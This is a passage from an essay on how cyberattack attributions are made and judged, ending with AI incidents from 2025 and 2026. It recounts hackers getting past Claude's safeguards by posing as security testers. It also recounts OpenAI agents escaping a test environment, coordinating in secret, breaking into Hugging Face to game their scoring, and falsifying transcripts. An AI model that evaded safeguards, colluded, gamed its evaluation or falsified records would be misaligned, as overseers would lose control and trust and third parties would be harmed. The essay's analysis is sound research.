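Several organisations have proposed that international bodies check attributions instead of rival governments. In 2014 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposed a council of states that would hear the accused government's defence and could award damages. In 2016 Microsoft proposed a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Its experts would come from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and would include people from at least the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. They would investigate major attacks and submit their findings to peer review.

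Microsoft then paid for a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In that study, *Stateless Attribution*, Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017) instead proposed a consortium of technical and policy experts with no state representatives. They argued that governments often accuse one another for political reasons and then withhold the evidence, and that member states might steer the consortium away from investigating their own operations. The consortium would publish its evidence and say how confident it was, but leave any punishment to others.

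Leaving governments out makes such a body more independent but denies it the best evidence. Davis and colleagues admit that without intelligence it could not reach a finding in some cases, and those are the cases in which the public most needs a checker. Microsoft's version might do better, but only if governments agreed to share their secrets with experts from rival countries. The comparison with the IAEA is also weak, because states have signed agreements that let its inspectors visit their nuclear sites, while no government has agreed to let foreign experts search its hackers' computers.

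Eichensehr doubts that one body should have the final word on attribution. Because no single body controlled attribution, CrowdStrike could name Russia in June 2016 without waiting for more hesitant governments. Different accusers can also persuade different audiences, and companies have a commercial reason to expose one another's mistakes. She would welcome a central body as one more participant. But most of the governments and companies confirming each other's claims are Western, which is a weakness of her preferred system.

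An attribution body can't gain worldwide authority if the states it is likely to accuse reject it, and the great powers want different things from such a body. Lu also recommends a regime modelled on the IAEA, but would place it within the United Nations, where governments would have a large say, whereas RAND's researchers wanted to keep governments out. China has repeatedly suggested that attribution is nearly impossible, which gives it an excuse to dismiss findings it dislikes. The CyberPeace Institute, a non-governmental organisation founded in 2019 to help civilian victims and investigate attacks, avoided the problem by not naming the attackers.

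## Who believes an attribution, and what changes their minds?

People who can't see the secret evidence have to judge an accusation by who makes it, how sure the accuser sounds and what they already think of the accused. Surveys reveal much more about how Americans want to respond to cyberattacks than about whether they believe the government has named the right culprit.

### What pollsters asked about Sony

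Pollsters asked the public about the Sony affair in December 2014, while specialists argued over the FBI's three clues. The polls' reported results don't directly show how many people thought North Korea was guilty.

In a survey of 1,000 adults on 18 and 19 December, Rasmussen Reports asked whether the US government should get involved if it was "proven that the North Korean government was behind" the attacks (*Questions - The Interview*, 2014). People could answer this whatever they thought of the evidence. The FBI accused North Korea on 19 December. On 21 and 22 December, the company asked 1,000 likely voters whether the United States should retaliate against North Korea or turn the matter over to the United Nations (*Questions - North Korea*, 2014). This question assumed North Korea's guilt instead of making it a condition.

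CNN and the polling company ORC interviewed 1,011 adults between 18 and 21 December. Gant News (2014) reported that the public considered the incidents "acts of terrorism on the part of North Korea", which combines judgments about who did it and what to call it. According to Mediaite's *Poll*, 61 percent considered the hack an act of terrorism. That figure would exclude anyone who blamed North Korea but thought "terrorism" was too strong a word, and include anyone who blamed independent terrorists.

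Some indirect signs suggest that most people accepted the accusation. Three-quarters of those polled wanted more economic sanctions against North Korea. But 84 percent had an unfavourable view of Kim Jong-un, so many might have wanted sanctions anyway. *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism*, a 2023 study of people in the United States, Britain and Israel, found them reluctant to describe attacks by unknown actors as cyberterrorism. If Americans felt the same way in 2014, many of the 61 percent probably had a culprit in mind.

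*More Americans disapprove of Sony film cancellation* (Milliken, 2014) reports another poll from that week, by Reuters and the polling company Ipsos, but gives results only about the film. Forty-seven percent disagreed with Sony's decision to cancel its release and 29 percent agreed.

### Does party decide what people think about Russia?

A poll about the 2016 election needs even more careful wording. "Russia interfered" could refer to any of the US government's three claims, so a Republican who accepts that the GRU hacked and leaked the emails, but not that Putin wanted to help Trump, might reasonably answer yes or no. The 2017 assessment did not try to answer the separate question of whether the leaks changed the result. If a single question covers all of this, people who disagree only about Trump can seem to disagree about the hacking.

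*Warring from the virtual to the real* (Kreps and Das, 2017) found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans or independents to regard Russia as unfriendly or an enemy. But the parties differed much less over how to respond to an imagined Russian cyberattack. About 36 percent of Republicans, 33 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of independents supported airstrikes, differences small enough to be due to chance. Sanctions were the exception, with support from 90 percent of Democrats, 81 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of independents.

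A later poll about a real attack found a similarly small partisan gap. Hackers had got into US government agencies through software made by SolarWinds, and the United States blamed Russia. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* describes a survey of 2,500 Americans in which 46 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans preferred to hit back with a cyberattack or physical force. Over 57 percent of the sample preferred a milder response, usually sanctions.

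These results fit the view that party politics made the DNC attribution more contested than the NotPetya one. But people can support sanctions for many reasons, so a narrow party gap in support doesn't show that the two sides find an accusation equally believable.

Leal and Musgrave (2022), in *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, tested belief more directly. They also found that Americans were divided over how threatening Russia was in cyberspace, and ran two experiments to find out whether people sincerely disagreed or were "partisan cheerleading", using their survey answers to support their own side. In the first experiment, Democrats and Republicans responded similarly when independent observers endorsed an attribution. But when the researchers linked the attribution to retaliation, Democrats seemed to answer strategically to avoid endorsing a proposal from then-President Trump.

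In the second experiment, the two parties again responded alike, and both viewed independent experts' evaluations much more favourably than the intelligence agencies'. Leal and Musgrave concluded that the division over Russia was largely superficial. If so, a poll about 2016 could exaggerate differences in people's beliefs, because answering "yes, Russia did it" is also a way to criticise Trump.

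### How sure does the government have to be?

Eric Jardine, Nathaniel Porter and Ryan Shandler looked for a "certainty threshold", the level of certainty at which the public will support a response. They gave 2,025 participants pairs of imagined attacks on the United States and asked which course of action they preferred, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024). For example, intelligence sources might be 70 percent certain that China was responsible in one scenario and 40 percent certain that Britain was responsible in the other. The scenarios also varied the type of retaliation and the risk of escalation.

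Support for retaliation fell as the government's certainty fell, and the researchers put the threshold at about 60 percent. But when the government was 50 percent sure, participants leaned more towards retaliating against China than against England. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

This difference has two plausible explanations. Participants may have found it hard to believe that Britain would attack the United States, and so thought the chance of its guilt was lower than 50 percent. Or they may have accepted the figure but been less willing to punish an ally. Their choices fit both explanations, because they chose between responses and did not say how likely they thought each country was to be guilty.

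Kreps and Das had earlier found no such effect of certainty. They recruited 2,000 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and showed them different descriptions of a Russian cyberattack. In some the attack stole money from banks, and in others it caused meltdowns at nuclear power plants. The descriptions also varied in whether CIA and FBI officials said Russia was "probably" or "almost certainly" responsible, and in whether their assessment had bipartisan support.

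Deaths had by far the largest effect, raising support for airstrikes by about 32 percentage points. Bipartisan agreement raised support for sanctions, a retaliatory cyberattack and airstrikes by about 6 points each. Changing "probably" to "almost certainly" made no appreciable difference.

Kreps and Das suggest that people may not have distinguished between the two phrases, or that the information about the parties outweighed the wording. The first explanation would reconcile their result with the later one, since the difference between 40 and 70 percent is much easier to notice than the difference between two adverbs. It would also be discouraging for intelligence agencies, which choose such words carefully. When Britain announced that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible for NotPetya, many listeners may have understood simply that Russia was responsible.

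*Responding to uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) varied how certain the attribution was and when it came, along with the type of attack and its effects. Hedgecock and Sukin combined certainty and timing into a measure of how covert an attack was, and found that covertness influenced support for retaliation more than anything else they tested. Unlike Kreps and Das, they found high support for retaliation regardless of the scale of the damage. The two studies used different scenarios, and the effect of deaths in the earlier experiment may not apply to attacks more ordinary than its extreme case of a nuclear meltdown.

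### What the experiments leave out

The experiments varied who endorsed an accusation, how sure the government was and what the attack did, but they did not compare a bare accusation with the same accusation plus server logs or malware that outsiders could check. That comparison would be the best test of Egloff's dispute with Rid and Buchanan over whether publishing details makes an accuser more credible. A researcher could also show one group weak clues, like the FBI's list of addresses in the Sony case, to find out whether they make an accusation less credible than no evidence at all.

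These studies also didn't test whether a second government's support makes people more likely to believe the first, though governments put a lot of effort into joint attributions. *Re-ordering accountability* counts twenty between 2015 and 2025, ranging from separate national statements to shared technical advisories. It would be useful to know whether the public notices the difference between an ally that investigated and one that simply agreed.

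Kreps and Das asked what would happen if intelligence agencies disagreed. The question is particularly relevant to the 2017 assessment, in which the NSA was less confident than the CIA and FBI that Putin had aspired to help Trump. Open disagreement might make the public doubt the conclusion, or it might reassure people that the agencies had debated it honestly.

Survey experiments also have general limits, which *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes in a discussion of research on cyber conflict. The experiments are short, so people may answer without weighing the consequences, and may describe their ideals more than what they would do. It is also hard to include an opponent who responds. A single answer to an imagined attack shows little about how people change their minds during a dispute that lasts for years.

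### Why the first explanation can be hard to dislodge

In *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty*, Schulzke (2018) argues that slow attribution itself influences public opinion. People dislike ambiguity about a frightening event, so they tend to settle on an explanation before investigators have a good one. *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* divides his argument into four mechanisms.

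The first is that politicians and officials have unusual influence over the story, because the public has little other information. Citizens may not know whether an attack has happened at all. Shandler gives the example of a supposed cyberattack on a Florida water plant that turned out to be an employee's mistake. The modest six-point effect of bipartisan agreement supports this explanation. Leaders can also disagree, as they did in the DNC case. In a presidential debate on 26 September 2016, before the US government had formally accused anyone, Trump suggested that the hacker might be Russia, China or somebody weighing 400 pounds. But Leal and Musgrave's results suggest that independent experts can compete with official sources, since both parties responded better to them than to intelligence agencies.

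Schulzke's second mechanism is that people blame familiar enemies. The China and England comparison is the best evidence for it, at least for retaliation. The Sony polls are also consistent with it, because North Korea was already extremely unpopular. But using past hostility as a clue can be reasonable, since hostile states are more likely to attack than friendly ones. It becomes a problem when people rely on it so heavily that they stop looking at other evidence, or when an attacker exploits it, as the hackers of TV5Monde did by posing as Islamic State.

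The third mechanism is that secrecy makes true accounts of cyberattacks resemble conspiracy theories. Both involve a small group doing something important in secret, and believers in either can't produce all the evidence. This resemblance makes it easier for sceptics to propose a different secret culprit, such as a disgruntled insider. Some of these beliefs last. Seth Rogen, who co-directed *The Interview*, still said in 2018 that he did not believe North Korea had hacked Sony. The polls and experiments above don't measure how common such beliefs are.

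Finally, Schulzke argues that delay makes it harder to hold politicians to account. By the time investigators know what happened, voters may have moved on, and many agencies and companies share the responsibility. The available surveys can't confirm this, but one experiment suggests that a report of an attack can do political damage before anyone decides whom to blame. Schneier's *Cyberattacks Shake Voters' Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party* describes a study of more than 3,000 voters around the 2024 presidential election. Some watched realistic but fictional news reports about cyberattacks, which reduced their trust in the election. The effect appeared in both parties and was strongest among those who had supported the losing candidate.

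Clement Guitton, another scholar of attribution, described public attribution in 2014 as a "game to convince an audience". On this view, the accused and other governments can also try to convince the audience. After the United States blamed North Korea for the Sony attack, the Russian government complained that the Americans had not presented direct evidence. In January 2017, less than a week after the US intelligence agencies published their assessment, the GRU used its Guccifer 2.0 persona to deny any connection with Russia and allege that the evidence was fake.

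The surveys suggest that Guitton's "audience" is several audiences. In the week the FBI accused North Korea, most Americans told pollsters they wanted more sanctions, while many security specialists were still asking for data. The specialists are a small group, but Leal and Musgrave's findings suggest that specialists' opinions can influence the public more than those of the intelligence agencies. A government that ignores its expert critics because most voters already agree with it may therefore be making a mistake.

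### One statement, two listeners

Distrust can be rational. An invented example shows how two people can hear the same accusation, reason correctly and reach different conclusions.

Suppose two listeners both think there is a 50 percent chance a state carried out an attack. They agree that if the state is guilty, there is a 90 percent chance the government will accuse it. They disagree about how often the government would make the same accusation if the state were innocent, through error, political pressure or dishonesty. The trusting listener says 10 percent of the time, and the wary listener says 60 percent.

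Now imagine 200 such cases, with a guilty state in 100 of them and an innocent one in the other 100. The government correctly accuses 90 guilty states. The trusting listener expects it to accuse 10 innocent ones as well, so 90 of the 100 accusations are right and her belief rises to 90 percent. The wary listener expects it to accuse 60 innocent states. For him, 90 of 150 accusations are right, and his belief rises only to 60 percent. In general, if *f* is the chance of an accusation when the state is innocent, the calculation is:

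belief after the accusation = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × *f*)

How much a second government's accusation adds depends on whether that government investigates independently. If it does, and is as reliable as the first, both governments will accuse 81 of the 100 guilty states. The trusting listener expects both to accuse only one innocent state, so her belief rises to about 99 percent. The wary listener expects both to accuse 36 innocent states, so his rises to 69 percent. If the second government always repeats what the first one says, neither listener learns anything new from it.

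| What the listeners learn | Trusting listener | Wary listener |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| One government accuses the state | 90% | 60% |
| A second government repeats the accusation | 90% | 60% |
| A second government checks independently and agrees | 99% | 69% |

Real allies often fall in between. Rupp and Paulus found that governments support one another's attributions "with or without their own attribution assessment". If the trusting listener sees an even chance that the second government merely repeated the first, its support raises her belief from 90 to about 94 percent.

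Published evidence can persuade the wary listener more than an ally's support can. Suppose the government also releases server logs, and both listeners think it could produce such logs in half of its true accusations but only one in twenty of its false ones. The wary listener's belief then rises from 60 to about 94 percent, and the trusting listener's from 90 to 99 percent. The wary listener's belief rises more because he had more doubt to begin with. But clues that would be just as easy to find if the accused state were innocent change neither listener's belief. A denial changes little, since a guilty state would probably issue one too.

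Two security specialists disagreed in much this way about the Sony accusation. In *The Reason I (Mostly) Believe the FBI About the Sony Hack*, published on 24 December 2014, Miessler (2014) accepted that the critics had made fair points about the evidence but mostly believed the FBI anyway. He began his explanation with a story about a man who had held a high-level security clearance all his life and worked on overseas operations. Schneier published his doubts the same day. He too found it hard to believe that the government would accuse North Korea so formally unless officials believed the accusation. But officials can sincerely believe something false, and his comparison with Iraq suggests he saw this as a real possibility.

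The security expert Richard Bejtlich predicted in January 2015 that nothing the FBI said would persuade the "Sony truthers", because they distrusted the government. He was right about anyone who thinks the government would make the accusation just as readily if it were false. In the calculation, that person stays at 50 percent however often officials repeat it.

In September 2015, Schneier wrote in *Good Article on the Sony Attack* that he now believed North Korea was responsible, and that an article about the US government's reaction had convinced him. Judging by a reader's comment on his post, that article was the New York Times report about the NSA's access to North Korean networks. Outsiders could not check the report either, but it gave a sceptic a reason to think a false accusation less likely.

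## How have disputed AI incidents been argued so far?

Two AI companies have asked the public to believe claims it can only partly check. In November 2025, Anthropic accused Chinese state hackers of using its AI model, Claude, to spy on about 30 organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, admitted that its AI agents had broken into another company. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using software tools and choosing its own steps. Both events were AI incidents, in which an AI system causes or attempts serious harm, either because people misuse it or because it acts against its operators' intentions.

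The most useful evidence about such an incident is usually the transcripts, which record each agent's instructions, reasoning and actions during a run. The company running the model normally holds them, so it can see an attack from the inside, much as the NSA could when it watched North Korea's networks. Victims have their own logs, but everyone else depends on what these companies choose to publish.

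### Anthropic accuses China

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. They targeted technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". During its ten-day investigation, the company banned the hackers' accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

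Anthropic claimed that the campaign took place, that a Chinese state-sponsored group carried it out, and that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. As in the DNC case, someone could accept the first claim and doubt the others.

The first claim rested on Anthropic's records of how the hackers had used Claude. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish indicators of compromise. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders therefore couldn't tell whether the campaign had reached them too. He contrasted this with a recent warning about Chinese state hackers from the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators.

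Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. According to The Stack, a technology news site, a specialist who goes by djnn wrote that it "smells like bullshit" because so little of it could be verified.

Jacob Klein, head of threat intelligence at Anthropic, answered that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The recipients could have searched their own networks, but Klein did not name them or say what they found.

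The campaign probably took place. Anthropic had notified victims and authorities who could have contradicted an invented story, and the story was partly embarrassing because the hackers had fooled its product. Most of the named critics objected to the missing detail but did not allege that Anthropic had invented the campaign.

### Office hours and a Chinese holiday

Anthropic gave less support for its second claim, that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. It repeated this throughout the report but did not explain how it reached that conclusion. Klein told CyberScoop that the hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that their targets suited the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. He also said they mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He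 added that he could not reveal all of the evidence.

The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence, but Anthropic did not publicly identify the servers or the earlier groups. The office hours are the same kind of weak clue that China's computer emergency team had used that January to accuse American hackers, so a reader who finds it unconvincing in one case should be unconvinced in both.

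Some specialists doubted the claim because of the hackers' choice of tool. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought a Chinese state group would have built its own system instead of using an American one whose owner was likely to catch it. She suggested the hackers wanted Washington to notice them. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI.

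This is a weak reason to conclude that China was not responsible. The Stack noted that OpenAI and the security company Volexity had already reported suspected China-linked hackers using AI in their operations. Hackers may use the best tool available, and these hackers had used false identities to get it.

A spokesman for the Chinese embassy, Liu Pengyu, called the attribution "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, which also noted that no independent agency had yet confirmed it. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking techniques, later added the campaign to its database and attributed it to a group with a "likely China nexus". But MITRE's descriptions of what the hackers did cite Anthropic's own report, so the entry, like New Zealand's statement on NotPetya,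 adds an institution's name to the attribution but not much evidence.

### What does 80 to 90 percent measure?

Anthropic based its third claim on the number, speed and pattern of requests. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, faster than a person could type instructions. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out. From this Anthropic inferred that Claude was analysing stolen material by itself, not explaining things to a human reader.

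Anthropic gave two examples of how Claude and the hackers divided the work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours looking for a way into a target and using it, while a person spent two to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the plan. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on the results. Measured by time, Claude's share would be between about 86 and 99 percent in both examples. But an hour of automated scanning may matter less than a minute spent choosing the target, and Anthropic did not explain how it had weighed different kinds of work.

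The figure also seems to leave out the preparation. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the system. People also chose the targets and checked the results, which Claude often exaggerated and sometimes invented. Klein estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, but said it was "not fully automatic". That is a more modest claim than the report's description of an attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

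Indicators of compromise would not have settled this question, because they don't show whether a person or a model issued the commands. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency, asked for more relevant evidence: prompts, samples of code, the model's failures and how often people had to step in. Anthropic could have taken most of that from its own records, though publishing the prompts might have helped other hackers.

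Outsiders have much less to go on. That October, Volexity had concluded that another suspected Chinese group was using AI, partly because the group worked fast and made some nonsensical decisions. It published indicators but acknowledged that no single piece of data could prove the use of AI. The AI company therefore has the best evidence on the third claim, but also the most to gain from it.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models, which compete with Anthropic's, out of existence. Meta had a commercial interest too, since it was releasing open models. The Stack noted that in 2024 Anthropic's head of security had to retreat from a claim that an earlier model could find complex software flaws, after a researcher showed that the model seemed to have hallucinated both the flaw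 and the fix.

Later events have made the third claim more plausible. Murray had suspected that Claude was too unreliable to do what Anthropic described. By July 2026, the security company Sysdig had documented a ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out entirely by itself, and OpenAI's agents had broken into a well-defended company without anyone telling them to. But these cases don't show how much of the work Claude did in September 2025.

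### Five days without a culprit

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had got into part of its systems and taken some internal data and login details. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events and concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had run the whole attack, but it did not know which model the attacker had used. The model might have been a commercial one with its safeguards disabled, or one that anyone could download.

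Hugging Face did not publicly name a suspect. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, seems to have assumed that people had started the attack on purpose. He said the company had probably caught it "before the initiating humans were put in the loop" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). After OpenAI came forward, Delangue said Hugging Face had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated, but the company had not mentioned a lab in its disclosure. He could have suspected a lab and still assumed that people had started the attack on purpose, since a criminal might have been misusing the lab's model.

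Others drew lessons before the attacker was identified. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used a Chinese one. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI and crypto czar, cited this as proof that limits on American models "actually impaired defensive security". His point about defenders was fair, but the attack turned out to have come from American models that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards, which complicated the case for loosening them.

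As late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company had not attributed the attack. By then OpenAI was close to the answer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the sequence:

- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data.
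- On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual activity.
- On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.
- On 21 July, it announced this publicly.

In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) blamed GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, and a more capable unreleased model. The models had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack.

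Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack but not identify the attacker. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* notes that the Chinese model explained some technical details without revealing the culprit, who was identified when OpenAI confessed. A confession is stronger evidence than an accusation when it exposes the speaker to lawsuits and ridicule, as this one did. Hugging Face also accepted the confession. TechCentral.ie quotes Delangue as writing that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent on their part".

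Although OpenAI's first account was right about who was responsible, it was incomplete and misleading about what happened. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but didn't mention that this was only after Hugging Face announced the breach. It also wrote that the models were trying to steal the answers to their test. Outside investigators later found that this was not the main reason for the breach.

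### Was it a marketing stunt?

Some people suspected the story was marketing. A commenter quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it "basically a marketing pitch", because a company that depended on investors was announcing that it had an extraordinarily powerful secret model. The writer Martin Alderson raised the same possibility in a headline, which Willison (2026) repeated on his blog: "The first known runaway AI agent - or a very bad marketing stunt?"

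Most of the named experts made a narrower complaint. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, but he did not doubt the break-in. He thought OpenAI had been reckless to reduce the safeguards, run the models in a poorly sealed environment and fail to watch them. Heather Ceylan, the head of information security at the software company Box, observed that the announcement made both companies look good. OpenAI could show off a frighteningly capable model, and Hugging Face, whose business is built on open models, could present itself as their champion.

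The stunt theory has several problems. Hugging Face had recorded the attack, told its customers and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI contacted it, so a hoax would have needed its help from the start. The story also damaged OpenAI, which had lost control of its models and failed to notice for about a week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused training after the incident. Astral Codex Ten took this as evidence against the theory, but allowed that OpenAI might have had other reasons to pause. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

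A better objection is to the word "rogue". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that the word drew attention away from the people who had switched off the safeguards. He also thought the models had simply followed their instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, replied in effect that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and that they appeared to have chosen the target themselves.

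Neither could check this in July, because it depended on the instructions and the transcripts. John Schulman, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, asked the company to publish a detailed transcript because he wanted to know whether the agent in charge knew about the hacking and how it had justified its behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, posted 13 points for OpenAI to investigate. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted companies to reveal more about how they use AI internally, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*.

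Hugging Face, the victim, at first disclosed more than OpenAI did. Fortune (2026) reported that when Hugging Face published a 23-page technical report at the end of July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier announcement.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, which had investigated the DNC intrusion, to check its understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's network, at Hugging Face and elsewhere. It also invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood would publish their findings and the terms of their work, but it made no such promise about CrowdStrike, so the public had less chance to judge the forensic side of the investigation.

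Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Greenblatt, who had been asking questions from outside a few days earlier. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. They had spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

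On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They objected that this collection might be incomplete, and OpenAI then provided more, bringing the total to about 1,300. It also gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

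They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could make their answers look legitimate. These findings corrected OpenAI's July account and showed why it was useful for outsiders to read the transcripts.

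The findings also helped settle the disagreement between Cools and Shea-Blymyer. The agents had instructions to solve each task in one particular way, and many joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. Cools was therefore wrong that they had only followed instructions, but he was right about the safeguards. The investigators thought the filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

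### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, officially 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's response. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reported that OpenAI had seen agents escaping from test environments as early as May. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did in one week of July, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have anticipated it.

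They also had too many long transcripts to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. It made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", a common insult for careless AI writing.

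The records were not entirely trustworthy. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, though the investigators found only small and obvious examples. The investigators also could not rule out that agents had altered the message records before OpenAI copied them on 20 July. Intelligence agencies have to consider whether an attacker left false traces to implicate someone else, but here the possible forgers had been working inside the company that kept the evidence.

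OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general account of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. The investigators negotiated wording to mark the cuts, and stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. This is better than the silent omissions in many intelligence summaries, because people outside OpenAI have vouched that every important cut is marked, but readers still can't judge how much those cuts matter.

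METR wrote in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It said these concerns had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but the investigators stood by their substantive conclusions.

They also defended the arrangement as a whole. OpenAI had let them in during its own investigation, answered their questions and provided more data when they asked, and they thought this set "an excellent precedent". No law seems to have required any of this, and without the visit the public would probably still believe that the agents were trying to get the answers.

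But the arrangement gave OpenAI a lot of influence over its own examination. It chose the investigators and the dates, supplied the evidence, could redact the report and could decide whether to invite the investigators back. The US senators who reviewed the 2017 assessment also had to accept redactions, but they could demand documents and did not need the CIA's goodwill to keep their jobs. METR's admission makes it easier to trust the investigators' honesty, but readers can't correct for the softening because the admission doesn't identify the passages affected.

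OpenAI's own report does not fill all the gaps. Forlini noted that it left out the exact prompt, contained no code and was less technical than Hugging Face's. METR's team had not seen it before publication and did not check its claims. Hugging Face's records are a better check on the attack itself, because the company began collecting them before it knew who was responsible. According to a passage from its technical report, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the intruder was inside its systems for about two and a half days, ending on 13 July. That fits METR's finding that the agents began the attack on 11 July. But OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's report, so the two accounts are not completely independent.

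### Three researchers lose their jobs

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

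Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

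OpenAI responded on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI did not say which information they had shared or which policies they had broken.

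Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers may have broken a rule while sincerely trying to help an outside investigation, and a company can have good reasons to protect its secrets. But OpenAI is asking people to trust the result of another internal inquiry without seeing the evidence, and the researchers may be unable to publish documents that would support their account. Brennan faces a similar problem with classified files.

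The dismissals could also affect future investigations, whoever is right. METR's team relied on OpenAI employees who volunteered to explain how they had collected the data and what they thought had happened. The three researchers said that OpenAI's communications about their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, employees may say less to outside investigators, even those the company invites in.

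### California goes to court

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The lawsuit could produce evidence that OpenAI does not want to volunteer.

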